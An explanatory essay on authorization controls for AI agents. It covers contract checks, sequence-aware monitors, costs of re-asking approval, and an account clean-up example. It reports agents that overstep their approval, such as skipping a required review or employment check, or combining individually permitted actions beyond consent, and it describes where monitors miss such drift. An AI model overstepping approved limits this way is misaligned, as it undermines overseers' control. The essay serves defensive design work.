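In the unsafe run, the agent selects the unreviewed version, then changes its plan to drop the review and treat the task as finished once production responds. The checker denies this plan as soon as the agent proposes it, so the routing never becomes possible. In the safe run, the new plan includes a review before the routing, and the checker allows it.

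A check against a plain list of permitted operations can't produce the last column. Its only inputs are the requested operation and the list, which are the same in both rows, so its result must be the same too. Permitting the routing lets the unsafe run through, and refusing it blocks the safe run. Zhu and Wang prove the general point with two operations that are each acceptable alone but not one after the other. A better list doesn't help, because the check would still lack a record of what the agent did earlier.

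The proof covers only checks that ignore both the current state and the past. If the system marks each version as reviewed or unreviewed, an effect test that reads the mark can tell the two runs apart without remembering any steps. The checker needs its own memory when an earlier step leaves no trace it can read. For example, to enforce a limit on the total number of records an agent may email, the checker must keep count.

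Zhu and Wang's example is constructed, but *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure in a live agent. In 22 of 60 runs, each action passed its own check, but together the actions went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that also tracked how the actions combined eliminated the failure.

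A system can also check the whole plan before the agent starts. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates the plan into a model of every path it could take and tests the model against rules about the order of steps. One rule is that the incident response team must give approval before anyone cuts a computer off from the network. If a plan leaves out the approval, the system shows the agent the path that breaks the rule, and the agent revises the plan before calling any tools.

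This check covers the plan as it stood at the start. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that repeating a full check after every change may be the right solution for small tasks. The repeated check would have to account for the steps already taken. Otherwise, an agent that had already bought the one item it was allowed to buy could pass the check with a new plan to buy it again.

### Testing the contract

Zhu and Wang built 48 workflows from software, data, administrative and infrastructure work, each in two versions. Both versions have the same contract, starting state and tools, but in one the agent stays within the contract and in the other it drifts outside it. They ran all 96 cases under the full contract check and under each of five simpler checks. The 48 harmless versions finished under all six checks, so the table shows only the drifted ones.

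| Check | Stopped in advance | Detected only afterwards | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted operations | 4 | 0 | 33 |
| List of operations and resources for each goal | 9 | 0 | 33 |
| Each step against its declared purpose | 9 | 0 | 33 |
| Final state | 4 | 33 | 33 |
| Whole sequence, including past steps | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Full contract | 48 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 48 drifted cases, the full check denied 43 and suspended five because their authorization was out of date. In 38 cases, it rejected the change of plan before the agent carried out any controlled operation.

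The sequence check also prevented every forbidden state, but it let through 11 cases with other problems: five used resources beyond the contract, five relied on outdated authorizations, and one lacked evidence about how its subgoals combined. The researchers had deliberately left information on these three points out of the sequence check, so the difference shows what each kind of information adds, not that the full check reasons better.

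The tests didn't use a language model. The researchers wrote each change of plan in advance and derived the correct outcome from the same kind of formal rules that the checker applies. The 48 workflows have only 25 distinct structures, and half of the workflows take their outlines from public benchmarks. The results show that the program applied its rules correctly to these cases, but not how often real agents drift or how often a contract would block a useful plan that its author hadn't foreseen.

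### Limits of the contract

The contract can use only operations, facts and resources that someone has registered beforehand. This closes a gap in intent binding, because an agent can't lower the licence bill by cancelling the support contract if that operation isn't registered. But it would also block the harmless alternative of removing the leavers' licences, unless the administrator had included it.

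The prototype lists the permitted sequences one by one, with at most 256 for each goal. Forty separate deletions can happen in 40! orders, about 8 × 10⁴⁷, so the administrator's contract would have to fix an order, such as alphabetical. Larger tasks would need a checker that can evaluate many orders at once. Speed is less of a problem, since the median check of a plan change took 84 microseconds in the main timing test.

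The design also assumes one approver and one contract. If the administrator approved the deletions and a finance manager separately approved changes to the licences, the checker would reject a plan that relied on both approvals.

Zhu and Wang allow a language model to draft the contract, provided that the person or a trusted service approves it. In the tests of intent certificates, models often misidentified the records that a request covered. A contract contains much more than that, including forbidden states and permitted orders, so the administrator would have a longer document to check for omissions, and the checker would enforce any mistakes she approved.

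### When asking again is worth its cost

When a plan fails, the agent should first look for another plan that its existing permissions cover. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) recommends this, and suggests reusing an approval as long as its conditions hold and new calls stay within its scope. The agent then needs to make a new request only if a plan requires wider permission. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle when the user revises an instruction. Its system cancels only the permissions that the revision affects and requests only those that are missing.

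A new request also has a price. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models the choice an agent faces after a disruption. It can repair the existing plan, make a new one, or abandon the goal, which includes handing the problem to a person. The value of each option is:

- *repair = V − Δ − c*ᵣ *− σD*ᵣ
- *replan = V − c*ₚ *− σD*ₚ
- *abandon = W*

*V* is the value of the best plan now available, and *Δ* is how much less the repaired plan is worth. The two *c* terms are the computing costs of repairing and replanning. The two *D* terms count the actions that differ from the old plan. The stability price, *σ*, is the loss each difference causes the people and systems that relied on the old plan, including anyone who approved it. *W* is the value of abandoning the goal.

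If replanning changes more actions than repair, repair is at least as good as replanning when

*σ ≥ (Δ + c*ᵣ *− c*ₚ*) / (D*ₚ *− D*ᵣ*)*.

Suppose a new plan would be worth $9 more than a repaired one after computing costs, but would change 20 actions instead of 2. Because the new plan changes 18 more actions, the repaired plan is at least as good if each changed action costs other people 50 cents or more. If planning costs nothing and *σ* is zero, the best policy is to replan after every disturbance, provided a new plan is worth more than abandoning the goal. Planning with a language model costs little, so an agent that ignores what its changes cost other people has little reason to keep an approved plan.

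Tewari also works out how much of a plan needs checking after one step fails. If 40 steps are independent, a failure affects only that step. If each step depends on the one before, a failure at a random point affects 20.5 steps on average, counting the failed one. So after a failure, more of the original approval still applies if it covered separate deletions than if it covered one long chain of steps.

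The model doesn't include asking a person about a particular change, but Tewari suggests a two-part penalty that can be adapted to this case. Any new review adds a fixed amount *σ*₀, and each changed action adds *σ*₁, so the penalty for asking about *D* changes is *σ*₀ + *σ*₁*D*.

For a plan outside the existing approval, the agent can't proceed without asking. Let *y* be the chance that the person agrees, and *g* the gain over the best plan that the agent already has permission to use. Asking is worth its cost if

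*yg > σ*₀ *+ σ*₁*D*.

If each licence costs $20 a month, deleting the three new accounts tonight instead of tomorrow saves about $2. That is too little to justify waking the administrator, so the request can wait until morning.

A harness can also ask about a plan that is within the approval, as a safeguard. Let *q* be the chance that the plan contains a harmful mistake, *r* the chance that the person would catch it, and *h* the cost of the harm. If the person approves every harmless plan, asking prevents an expected loss of *qrh*, and is worth its cost if

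*qrh > σ*₀ *+ σ*₁*D*.

Suppose a wrong deletion would cost $2,000, the chance of one is 5 per cent, and an interruption costs $30. The expected loss without asking is $100. The paid testers in Anthropic's August study refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands. At that rate, asking would prevent $13.60 of the expected loss, which is less than the interruption costs. The volunteers who used Hossain and colleagues' best interface refused 75.8 per cent of unsafe requests. At that rate, asking would prevent $75.80. The two studies used different tasks, so these rates are only illustrative, but they show that a better approval screen can make an interruption worthwhile.

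The agent shouldn't estimate these quantities itself, because it will ask too rarely if it underestimates *q*. When the contract requires permission, the agent should ask even if the expected loss from not asking is low. That loss should determine only whether to ask when the contract doesn't require it.

When disruptions are frequent, it can be better to wait and ask for approval once. In a two-period version of Tewari's model, revising a plan costs *κ* and another disruption follows with probability *p*. Keeping a flawed plan is cheaper as long as its flaws cost no more than *κ*/(2 − *p*) per period. With a revision cost of $30, the limit rises from $15 if no further disruption is coming to $30 if one is certain. Tewari checked the results mathematically and by computer but ran no experiments with agents.

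### Three layers for the account clean-up

A harness can combine all three bindings. Suppose that before going to bed, the administrator approves the list of 42 names and a contract for the task. The contract lets the agent read employment records and delete leavers' accounts through the account system. It requires an employment check before each deletion, forbids deleting a current employee's account, and gives no access to the database. Under the contract, the task is finished when every leaver on the list has lost their account.

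The bulk command fails because each call is limited to 25 accounts. The agent then proposes deleting the 40 remaining listed accounts in batches of 25 and 15. The contract check denies this plan because it skips the employment checks, just as the unsafe deployment skipped the review. The agent proposes a second plan that includes the checks, finds the employee on leave, and removes that person's account from the list. The contract permits the agent to delete the other 39 accounts in batches of 25 and 14 without waking the administrator.

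Just before each batch, the harness works out which accounts the call would delete and compares them with the approved list. If the agent had added the three new accounts and they belonged to leavers, the contract would have allowed their deletion, but the effect check would have blocked the call because the administrator never saw those names.

Finally, the harness computes a digest of the call it has just checked, stores the call, and runs it once. The administrator never sees the digest or the call. The literal binding ties the call to the harness's checks rather than to her approval, so it protects against a last-minute substitution without prompting her again.

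This arrangement also helps when the baseline changes during the run. The first batch changes the account list, but the harness checked that change and can update its record to match. Any other relevant change, such as a colleague rehiring someone, suspends the run until the remaining plan passes the check again.

| What goes wrong | Contract | Account list | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent plans to delete the account of the employee on leave | catches | misses | misses |
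| The agent deletes listed accounts directly in the database | catches | misses | misses |
| The agent adds new accounts that belong to leavers | misses | catches | misses |
| Someone alters the call after the checks | misses | misses | catches |
| The personnel records wrongly say that a listed person has left | misses | misses | misses |
| The company needs a leaver's account for a court case, but nobody wrote that down | misses | misses | misses |

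The last row describes a limit on any such system. *Agenra* (2026), a design for an authorization checker with formally verified code, acknowledges that a monitor can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy. The layers also depend on the same facts, so one wrong personnel record can defeat all of them.

A third gap remains even when the records are right and the rule is in the contract. Under the earlier rule, nobody outside the personnel department may learn who is on leave. After the clean-up, the agent tells the IT team that it deleted 39 of the 40 remaining accounts. It would have reported 40 if everyone on the list had left, so a reader who knows how the agent works can infer that one person still has a job.

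Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't catch any violation of this kind, even if it remembers every earlier step. None of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. A harness can avoid this leak by sending the IT team the same "clean-up finished" message however many accounts the agent deleted.
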